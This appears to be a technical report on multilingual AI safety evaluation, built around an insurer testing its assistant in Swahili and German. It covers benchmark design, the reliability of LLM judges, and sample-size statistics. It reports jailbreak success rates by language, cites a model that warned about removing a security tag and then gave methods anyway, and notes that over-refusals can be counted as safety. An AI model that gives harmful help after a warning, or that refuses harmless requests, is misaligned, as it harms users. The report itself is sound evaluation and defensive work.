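*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from English and Russian to Malay and Bengali, built from translated, adapted and native material. It does not include German or Swahili.

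The researchers first translated each English prompt with Google Translate or a language model. A language model then listed the translation's errors and scored, from 0 to 1, how well it would work as a safety test. If the score was too low, a model rewrote the prompt, changing names, currencies, addresses and idioms to suit the country. Finally, people with native or near-native command of the language reviewed and corrected the text.

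The researchers checked samples of 500 prompts in Bengali and Malay. When a language model simply translated the prompts, 71% of the Bengali ones and 36% of the Malay ones had errors. The full four-step process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Many of the original errors may have been small, since the reviewers also looked for problems such as a foreign currency or an unnatural idiom.

One of the instructions allowed the adapted prompt to be more harmful than the original but never less, which could distort comparisons with English. A more blatant request is often easier to recognise and refuse, so some of the adapted prompts may be easier for a model to handle safely than the English ones.

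The native material came from online forums, social media and native speakers. Ning and colleagues used two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, to pick out the harmful texts. Guard models, including MD-Judge, tend to do worse outside English, so the selected texts probably include too many of the harms that existing filters already detect and too few of those they miss.

The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 in two ways. They asked each model to pick the unsafe prompts from a list, and they also gave it prompts to answer. A "vulnerability score" combines the results, with lower scores being better:

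| Model | English | Thai | Bengali | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 6 | 24 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 37 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 21 | 23 | 27 |

Only four of the nine models scored best in English. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in Hungarian than in Bengali, although Hungarian has more text online. Claude's low score in Thai is less impressive than it looks, because the model was also especially likely to treat harmless Thai prompts as unsafe. Ning and colleagues could see this only because they included harmless prompts that sound risky.

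### Harms that a translated test leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as harmful depends partly on local laws, institutions and customs. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test set, has seven categories specific to the country, including misinterpretations of Pancasila (the state's founding philosophy), regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. None of these is in the standard lists of harms used for most English tests.

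IndoSafety also found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in the regional languages Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Human and machine translators usually produce formal language, so translated test prompts may miss unsafe responses to everyday language.

Tasawong and colleagues tested filters on local taboos in SEA-SafeguardBench and found that local harms can be hard to recognise in English too. Many of the insurer's Kenyan customers will write in English, so it should also test its assistant on Kenyan scenarios in English.

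Researchers have started to list local harms systematically. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. Zhao and colleagues took their categories from regulations instead, which makes the categories easier to trace to a source but will miss taboos that no regulator has written down.

Prompts written by native speakers do not necessarily cover local issues. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. Most of its 11 categories, such as violence, self-harm and racism, would suit any country. The set's wording is more of an advantage for testing a public assistant, because the prompts average fewer than nine tokens and resemble what a person might type, often from the viewpoint of a young or vulnerable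 user.

But all the prompts are in standard Albanian. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out dialect and slang could lead testers to underestimate the risks. They also report no results for any model, so the set does not yet show that native Albanian prompts reveal failures that translated ones miss.

Who writes the prompts also affects what a test covers. AraSafe contains 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A Swahili set written entirely in Tanzania might miss Kenyan institutions and slang.

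### The languages that test sets cover

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. The papers' test sets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, and German was also among the ten most common. Burmese, Tagalog and Nyanja (a language of southern Africa) appeared once each. About 85% of the sets included an Indo-European language, while only about a fifth included any from the Niger-Congo family, which contains Swahili and more than a thousand other languages.

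Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 test sets, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Nine of the 10 ability tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with only 7 of the 27 safety tests. Researchers evidently can find native speakers and collect data in these languages, but they have done so less often for safety. Eight of the 37 sets contain only native material, and most of the others mix native, translated and generated text.

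Eighteen of the 27 safety tests make no allowance for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measure how often systems wrongly block or refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, a filter that treats statistically unusual text as suspicious blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions in mixed languages.

These gaps reflect safety research's wider focus on English. In their 2025 review, Yong, Ermis and colleagues found that safety researchers rarely study languages other than English on their own, and that papers on English often document their choice of language poorly.

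The insurer can easily find German test prompts. Fewer exist in Swahili, but it can download some for free from the joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute.

### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants wanted to develop a common method and find out whether an LLM judge could replace human graders.

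The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated partly by machine, with checks by native speakers. For some languages, they translated only part of the set.

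The exercise tested two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* described it in February 2025. Both models are now more than two generations behind, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the lessons about prompts and graders still apply.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human experts graded the same answers, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model. On average, the experts accepted 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other (the report does not identify which is which). Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it.

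Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Japanese testers measured how often the jailbreaks succeeded:

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% |

These rates do not apply directly to a finished product, because the testers put the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single message, which makes it easier for a model to confuse the two.

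In most languages, safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest. English did worse than several other languages on privacy, by up to 14 points. French was within about one point of English overall, but it did 6 to 8 points better on private information and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

The exercise also exposed problems with translated prompts. One was a request for something that would have infringed the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But the Canadian team, which graded Cantonese answers for a Canadian setting, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model would therefore have scored well for refusing a legal request.

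### When the judge disagreed with the experts

The judge and the experts disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |

The amount of training data does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more of it than Swahili. Differences between the human graders may partly explain it. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi had only one. Four Korean graders often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

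The Japanese team also notes that graders could see the judge's verdicts. Seeing a verdict tends to influence people's own judgment, so the true disagreement may be larger than these figures.

The figures may also be an unreliable measure of the judge's ability in each language, because the models often answered in a different one. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. The judge hardly needed to understand Cantonese to grade those answers. The low figure for Swahili may have a similar explanation, since the Kenyan team reported that many answers were partly or wholly in English.

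The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a model told a French user that removing a shop's security tag without permission was illegal, and then listed ways to remove one. The judge often accepted such answers, apparently because of the warning.

The judge also failed to recognise many refusals. In Farsi, it usually missed them unless they came at the start of the answer, and polite Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. French, Japanese and Korean answers also tended to avoid a blunt "no". Position doesn't account for every miss, because the judge also missed a Swahili refusal that began with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't").

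In other cases, the judge lacked local knowledge. One Farsi answer declined to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sending such information through popular messaging apps. The human grader considered this unsafe, but the judge accepted it.

Vij and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge is a useful starting point but needs human oversight. They recommend trying several judges, with instructions in different languages and wordings. A follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges and translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task.

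*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tested models in languages used in Singapore, reports better results with its LLM judge, which agreed closely with people on a sample of answers. That supports using that judge for those tasks, but the insurer could not infer much from it about a different judge in Swahili.

### How to check a judge in one language

To validate a judge in Swahili, the insurer needs a sample of Swahili answers, each labeled independently by at least two native speakers who haven't seen the judge's verdict. If the labelers often disagree, the insurer should clarify the grading rules before concluding that the judge is wrong.

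The simplest measure is the share of answers on which judge and humans agree. But if most answers are acceptable, a judge that accepted everything would agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if they assigned labels at random but kept their overall shares of "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

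The joint test provides a real example. These are the verdicts on 400 Japanese answers from Model 1:

| | Experts: acceptable | Experts: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

observed agreement = (319 + 41) ÷ 400 = 0.90

chance agreement = (359/400 × 319/400) + (41/400 × 81/400) = 0.737

kappa = (0.90 − 0.737) ÷ (1 − 0.737) = 0.62

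The judge agreed with the experts on 90% of answers, but it missed 40 of the 81 they found unacceptable. It would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 10%, when the experts put it at 20%. All of its errors were approvals of answers the experts had rejected, so only its rejections were reliable.

For Model 2, the judge agreed with the experts on 95% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.52. The experts rejected just 30 answers, and the judge missed 19 of them. Raw agreement rose because there were fewer unacceptable answers to miss, even though the judge caught a smaller share of them. The insurer should therefore look at the judge's recall as well as kappa.

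The judge did even worse at recognising refusals. It counted 67 among Model 1's answers (17% of the prompts), while the experts counted 152 (38%).

Kappa has no universal pass mark, and experts can struggle to agree on questions that seem simple. When Mustafa and Wu independently scored 12 of their test sets, they gave the same score 51% of the time, and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.43. Kappa was only 0.21 for their scores of how much of a test set was native material. An unclear rubric can cause disagreement in any language. In one hate-speech project, human graders agreed more closely in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English.

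A small random sample may contain too few unsafe answers to measure recall. The insurer can save effort by using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people check. Suppose the judge marks 60 of 2,000 Swahili answers as unsafe. Native speakers check all 60, plus a random 300 of the other 1,940. They confirm 50 of the 60 and find 6 unsafe answers among the 300. That 2% suggests about 39 missed answers among the 1,940:

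estimated recall = 50 ÷ (50 + 39) = 56%

The estimate is rough because it depends on just six answers. A kappa calculated from these 360 answers would not apply to all 2,000, because the sample heavily overrepresents unsafe verdicts.

The last check is for answers that are harmless only because the model did not understand the question. In one French case, a model had instructions not to discuss space travel. It misread a question about the first crewed moon landing as one about the largest country in the world, and was counted as obeying. Some Telugu answers were incomprehensible, and some Swahili answers only repeated the prompt. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that fit neither verdict.

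The insurer should give its graders, human or machine, at least four labels: refusal, safe help, harmful help, and misunderstood or unusable. Suppose that out of 100 harmful Swahili requests, the assistant refuses 50, gives harmful help with 20 and produces nonsense for 30. A grader with only two labels, safe and harmful, would count 80% of the answers as safe. But the assistant gave harmful help with 29% of the 70 requests it understood.

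Native speakers should also write a harmless prompt of similar length and vocabulary to match each harmful one. If the assistant answers the harmless prompts sensibly but produces nonsense for the harmful ones, poor Swahili is probably not the whole explanation. If it produces nonsense for both, the insurer has a language problem to fix before a Swahili safety score can mean much.

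## What a difference between two languages' scores means

Suppose the insurer has good Swahili prompts and a judge it has checked, and its assistant gives unsafe responses to 2% of harmful requests in English and 5% in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, but the gap could also come from a few prompts that most models handle badly in Swahili, from translations that changed what a prompt asks for, or from chance. The insurer needs to know the cause, because buying a better model will not fix a mistranslated prompt.

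Even a grader with the same overall accuracy in both languages can create a gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the unsafe response rate that a judge will report on average:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems both respond unsafely half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same can happen with two languages. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both English and Swahili, and the judge has a false positive rate of 1% in each but catches 95% of unsafe answers in English and only 60% in Swahili. The insurer will then measure 10.4% in English and 6.9% in Swahili.

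### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), from Stanford University, is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (not the team that compared English and translated system prompts) put the 315 MultiJail prompts to 16 models in ten languages. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, the maker of Grok. The researchers ran most of them at several levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. They collected ten answers per prompt in each language from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

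They analysed the grades with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. In this case the pupils are models, and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. The other symbols are:

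| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model responds in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt for every model | Language |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict | Prompt and language |
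| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Take a fairly safe model and a fairly easy prompt, with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = −1. In another language, suppose that δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5:

English: σ(2 − (−1)) = σ(3) = 95%

Other language: σ((2 − 0.3) − (−1 + 0.2 + 0.5)) = σ(2) = 88%

The unsafe response rate rises from about 5% to 12%. Half of the decline in the log-odds of a safe response, from 3 to 2, comes from this prompt, and the rest comes from the model and the language. But a model with δ = −1, in a language where γ and τ are zero, would also respond safely 88% of the time. The percentage alone therefore does not distinguish a model that is weak in the language from a prompt that is unusually hard in it.

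The gap also depends on how hard the prompts are. If β is 2 instead of −1, the same weaknesses lower the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 27%, a gap of 23 points instead of 7. Two test sets can therefore produce very different gaps for the same model and language, even if the underlying weaknesses are the same.

With many models and prompts, the pattern of failures can help separate the causes. If almost every model does worse on almost every Swahili prompt, the analysis attributes this to γ. If only one model does worse, the analysis attributes this to δ for that model, and if most models fail on one prompt, to τ for that prompt.

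This separation also depends on assumptions. Adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ would leave all the predictions unchanged, and a similar trade is possible between γ and δ. To limit the first problem, Zhang and colleagues chose as "anchors" the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages. They assumed that τ was close to zero for these prompts and that most other values of τ were small. They checked the choice of anchors with simulated data resembling their own. When a tenth of the simulated prompts had a real gap, 2.5% of the chosen anchors had one too. When half of the prompts had a gap, 27% of the anchors did. The estimates are therefore useful for finding prompts that may have a real gap, but they aren't precise measurements.

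The researchers then hid the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. On average, the predictions ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that refused one kind of harm also tended to refuse the others, which fits the evidence for a shared refusal mechanism. When the researchers instead hid the results for one developer's models, a simple table of other models' results on each prompt in each language predicted the hidden results slightly better than the formula did.

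Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend similar methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They favour statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and divide the variation in scores among its sources. *RedVox* (2026) used a related method on AI models that process speech. The odds of an unsafe or controversial response were higher in every other language tested than in English, but the choice of AI model had the largest effect. The odds were 30 times as high for Voxtral as for OpenAI's GPT-realtime2. If the OpenAI model failed once in 100 requests, Voxtral would fail about 23 times.

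### Models that were least safe in English

The most surprising result of the Stanford study is that 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe response rate in English. The reversal was concentrated in two of the five model families:

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe response rate across all ten languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 |
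| Gemini | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 |

The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali prompts. Most of this gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

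The count of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because most models appear several times with different settings. When the researchers kept one configuration of each model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come last by chance in about one model in ten, so 6 is still more than expected. But models from the same developer tend to behave alike, so the six results aren't independent.

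Zhang and colleagues considered several other explanations for the reversal:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers found | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The models did not understand the other languages | Only 2.2% of Grok's answers in three low-resource languages showed a failure to understand | The check counted any engagement with the topic as understanding |
| The judge was more lenient outside English | Two people agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of 300 answers | There were only 30 answers per language, and graders used Google Translate for most languages |
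| The choice of English as the reference language produced the result | With each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was still least safe in 19 to 22 configurations | The study's other assumptions stayed the same |
| MultiJail has some peculiarity | On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English | They were not the same 22 |
| Prompts written in English work best in English | Awkward translations should make models less safe, and should affect all developers' models | The study had no matching prompts written by native speakers |

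There is fairly strong evidence that poor understanding does not explain the lower unsafe response rates in low-resource languages. After the researchers removed answers that showed incomprehension, Grok's rate was still higher in English (22.3%) than in Javanese (16.1%), Swahili (15.0%) and Bengali (12.5%). They also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English. Typically, the English answer gave detailed help and the one in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

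The check on XSafety supports the general point that English can be the least safe language, but it is harder to interpret. Eight Grok configurations did worst in English on MultiJail but not on XSafety, while the reverse was true of eight GPT configurations. The researchers ran this check only once, so chance may explain some of the changes, and they excluded eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. An insurer that used only one of these test sets could reach the wrong conclusion about whether a given model is safer in English.

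The argument about English-written prompts is the weakest. An awkward translation can also make a request less threatening or less effective, which would make models look safer in the other language. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They gave 14 models harmful requests on security and crime, written by experts to get round the models' safeguards. On a scale of harm from 0 to 100, the answers scored about 10 points lower when the requests were in Korean. When the researchers reduced the requests to one or two plain sentences, the Korean scores were only slightly lower than the English ones in commercial models, and were higher in open models. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from wording that worked better in English. Wording may explain less of the Stanford result, because MultiJail consists mostly of short, plain questions.

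Lee and colleagues also repeated MultiJail with 13 models, most of them different from those in the Stanford study. The average unsafe response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, but the gap varied widely between models. In low-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B was 17.4 points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe, while seven of the 13 models were slightly safer. Lee and colleagues state that all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within 1 point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

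The reversal may already be out of date for Grok. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the newer Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and across all four languages. Two DeepSeek models were still slightly safer outside English. But the test includes none of the low-resource languages in which the older Grok models scored so differently than in English.

### Translation errors in MultiJail

Many studies rely on MultiJail partly because native speakers are supposed to have checked it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) still describes MultiJail's prompts as manually verified. But when Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the reviewers found problems with 11% of the translations, rating 40 as poor or unintelligible and another 66 as having noticeable problems.

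Across the whole test set, translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap (the square of the correlation). Nearly nine in ten of the reviewed translations were at least good, so quality varied too little to explain much. A hastily translated Swahili test could have many more errors and a larger effect. The Stanford study also had no native speakers to rate its Swahili prompts and relied on automatic quality scores instead.

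A few bad translations had a large effect on individual prompts. The reviewers found six severe errors, four in Bengali and two in Chinese, among the prompts with the most extreme values of τ. In one, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about warming it up. In another, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging somebody's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

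Only 43% of the answers to the Bengali car question counted as safe, even though the translation had softened the request. A model is more likely to answer a question about warming up a car, and the judge evidently still classed many of the answers as unsafe. A translation error can therefore create an apparent safety failure as well as hide a real one.

The car prompt also affects the study's conclusions about kinds of harm. Among the 100 largest values of τ, theft had the highest average, 4.02 across 18 combinations of prompt and language. At least eight of the 18 are the car prompt in different languages. Without those eight, theft's average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of an abstract harm that carries over well between languages. Theft therefore ranks first because of a single phrase that is hard to translate.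 Weapons and fraud remain higher, at 2.7 and 2.8, so the study's conclusion that physical harms carry over less well may still be partly right. The Thai version of the car prompt had one of the largest gaps, although the reviewers did not rate its translation as poor, so mistranslation may not be the only problem.

Some accurate translations also had large score gaps. The native speakers looked at 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For instance, a Bengali prompt asked for somebody's US Social Security number, which may not seem sensitive to a reader in Bangladesh. In five of the 12, the request also seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone. The sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

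GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless in their wording. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's own credit card details. If a model answers that question in English but refuses it in Swahili, the test can count the over-refusal as better safety.

### Zero failures in 75 prompts

Chance can produce a gap even without any of these problems. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English test set, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, graded the answers. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop, so a company with a small budget could realistically run a similar one.

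Gaikwad left out the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics when asked but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. For the other 75 requests, the results were:

| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |
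| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |

The model may sometimes fail in English even though it produced no unsafe responses to the 75 English prompts. A model with a true unsafe response rate of 4% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 75 prompts without a failure (0.96⁷⁵ = 0.047). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a shortcut that medical researchers use for such cases, called the rule of three. If no harm occurs in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3 ÷ n, which gives 4% for 75 prompts.

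The usual formula for error bars fails here:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

When p is zero, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which Gaikwad used. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.9% for 0 out of 75, and from about 5.5% to 19.7% for Swahili's 8 out of 75.

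Gaikwad pooled the results for the five languages other than English, which gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts, and compared them with the English results. According to a standard test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 0.13% of the time. That overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, and a request that is unusually hard to refuse may cause a failure in all five. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, for a mathematics test with the same questions in ten languages, the correct standard error was almost twice as large as the one calculated as if all the questions were independent.

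A better approach is to compare English with one language at a time, request by request. The model had no failures in English, so it handled all eight requests that failed in Swahili safely in English. If the two languages were equally safe, a request that failed in only one of them would be equally likely to fail in either. The chance that all eight would fail in the same language is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. For the five failures in Tagalog, the chance is 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

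Testing five languages also creates five chances for a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by five, and only the results for Swahili and Bengali are below 1%. A less strict standard correction would also include Hindi and Yoruba. So there is reasonable evidence that the measured rate is higher in Swahili than in English, but almost none about which of the five languages is worst.

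The experiment also doesn't show why the rates differ. Gaikwad acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of translation, the grader, the training data and culture. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers that the guard model flagged. Wang and colleagues found that the same Llama model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, about nine times Gaikwad's rate. The two studies used different requests and grading methods, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

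### How many prompts a comparison needs

The insurer can calculate in advance how many prompts it needs. It first has to choose the smallest difference it wants to detect, such as 2% in English against 5% in Swahili. It also has to set two error rates. A significance level of 5% means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of prompts per language is then approximately:

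n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so about 590 prompts per language is a sensible target. With 75 prompts, the insurer would have less than a one in five chance of detecting this difference. MultiJail's 315 prompts per language would be enough to distinguish 2% from about 6.5%, but not from 5%.

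Small differences require very large tests. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800 prompts per language.

Comparing more languages also increases the number. With nine separate comparisons against English, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 37% if each used the 5% limit. Dividing the limit by the number of comparisons solves this but makes real differences harder to detect:

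| Comparison of 2% with 5%, at 80% power | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| English and Swahili | About 590 |
| English with German and with Swahili | About 710 |
| English with nine other languages | About 980 |

The insurer can often use fewer requests if it tests the same ones in both languages and compares the answers in pairs, as Miller recommends. Pairing removes some of the variation that comes from the choice of requests. In the best case, every request that fails in English also fails in Swahili, and about 250 pairs are enough. If the failures in the two languages are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the insurer still needs about 590. It won't know beforehand which case applies, so it should plan for the larger number or run a small pilot test.

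Pairing works only if the translations ask for the same thing. For Swahili prompts with no English equivalent, such as the request for a fake M-Pesa receipt, the insurer would have to compare the two languages' results as separate groups.

Asking the same questions repeatedly does not replace asking more questions. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful English prompts, 20 times each, with different random choices and levels of randomness. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial help or full help) changed between runs. The figure was 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model Gaikwad tested. Some of these changes were errors by the judge, but if Gaikwad repeated the experiment, the English result could still easily be one or two failures instead of none.

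Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces this kind of noise but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, ten answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by 60%, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Counting every answer as a new test item would make the result look much more certain than it is. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

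Repeating each prompt is more useful for finding prompts that sometimes fail than for estimating the overall unsafe response rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared 5 answers per prompt with 150. For Qwen2.5-7B, the unsafe response rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had failed at least once doubled from 771 to 1,554. The number of prompts that fail at least once is therefore comparable between two languages only if each prompt gets the same number of attempts in both.

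This matters more in low-resource languages such as Swahili. Zhang and colleagues found that more prompts in low-resource languages got a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. If the insurer asks each Swahili question only once, it can still estimate the overall unsafe response rate, but it will miss many of the requests that its assistant sometimes answers unsafely.

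## A test plan for each language a product is offered in

A small team can test the insurer's assistant in each language without special equipment. The team needs native speakers, several hundred prompts in each main language, and pass criteria set in advance. Public benchmarks and company pledges offer little help with Swahili, so the insurer will have to do most of the testing itself, as Microsoft tells its customers to do.

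### Choosing the languages

The team should start with the languages customers write in, which may differ from those in the app's menu. It could draw 1,000 recent messages at random from each country, remove personal details and ask staff who know the local languages to sort the messages by language. A single figure for Kenya would combine English, Swahili and Sheng, which the assistant may handle very differently.

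Dialects, mixed languages and unusual spellings need their own entries on the list. Some Kenyan customers might type Gujarati in Latin letters, for example, and a filter that works on Gujarati script may not recognise it. The sample will miss people who stopped using the assistant or switched to English because it worked badly in their language. Call-centre staff can say which languages callers ask for.

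To rank the entries, the team can multiply the number of messages in each by the share that concern something serious, such as suicide, threats or fraud. Suppose customers send 40,000 messages a month in English, mostly about motor policies, and 5,000 in Swahili, mostly about life policies. If 0.1% of the English messages and 2% of the Swahili ones are serious, that makes 40 serious messages in English and 100 in Swahili, so Swahili ranks first.

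The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, published a brief in July 2026 on how to choose languages for safety tests. The brief deals with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, so it applies to an insurer only by analogy. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers: high-priority languages get full coverage, others get basic coverage, and low-resource languages get at least a safety floor. The choice of languages depends on the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, the amount of data available and the threats in each region.

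The insurer could adapt the tiers like this:

| Tier | Languages (hypothetical) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | English, German, Swahili, Swahili mixed with English | 590 harmful and 590 harmless prompts, every layer |
| Basic | Sheng, Turkish | 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts, whole product only |
| Safety floor | Gujarati in Latin letters, Polish and others with few messages | 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, whole product only |

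Swahili is in the top tier here even though it is a low-resource language, because minimum testing would not be enough for a company that sells life insurance in Kenya.

### Collecting the prompts

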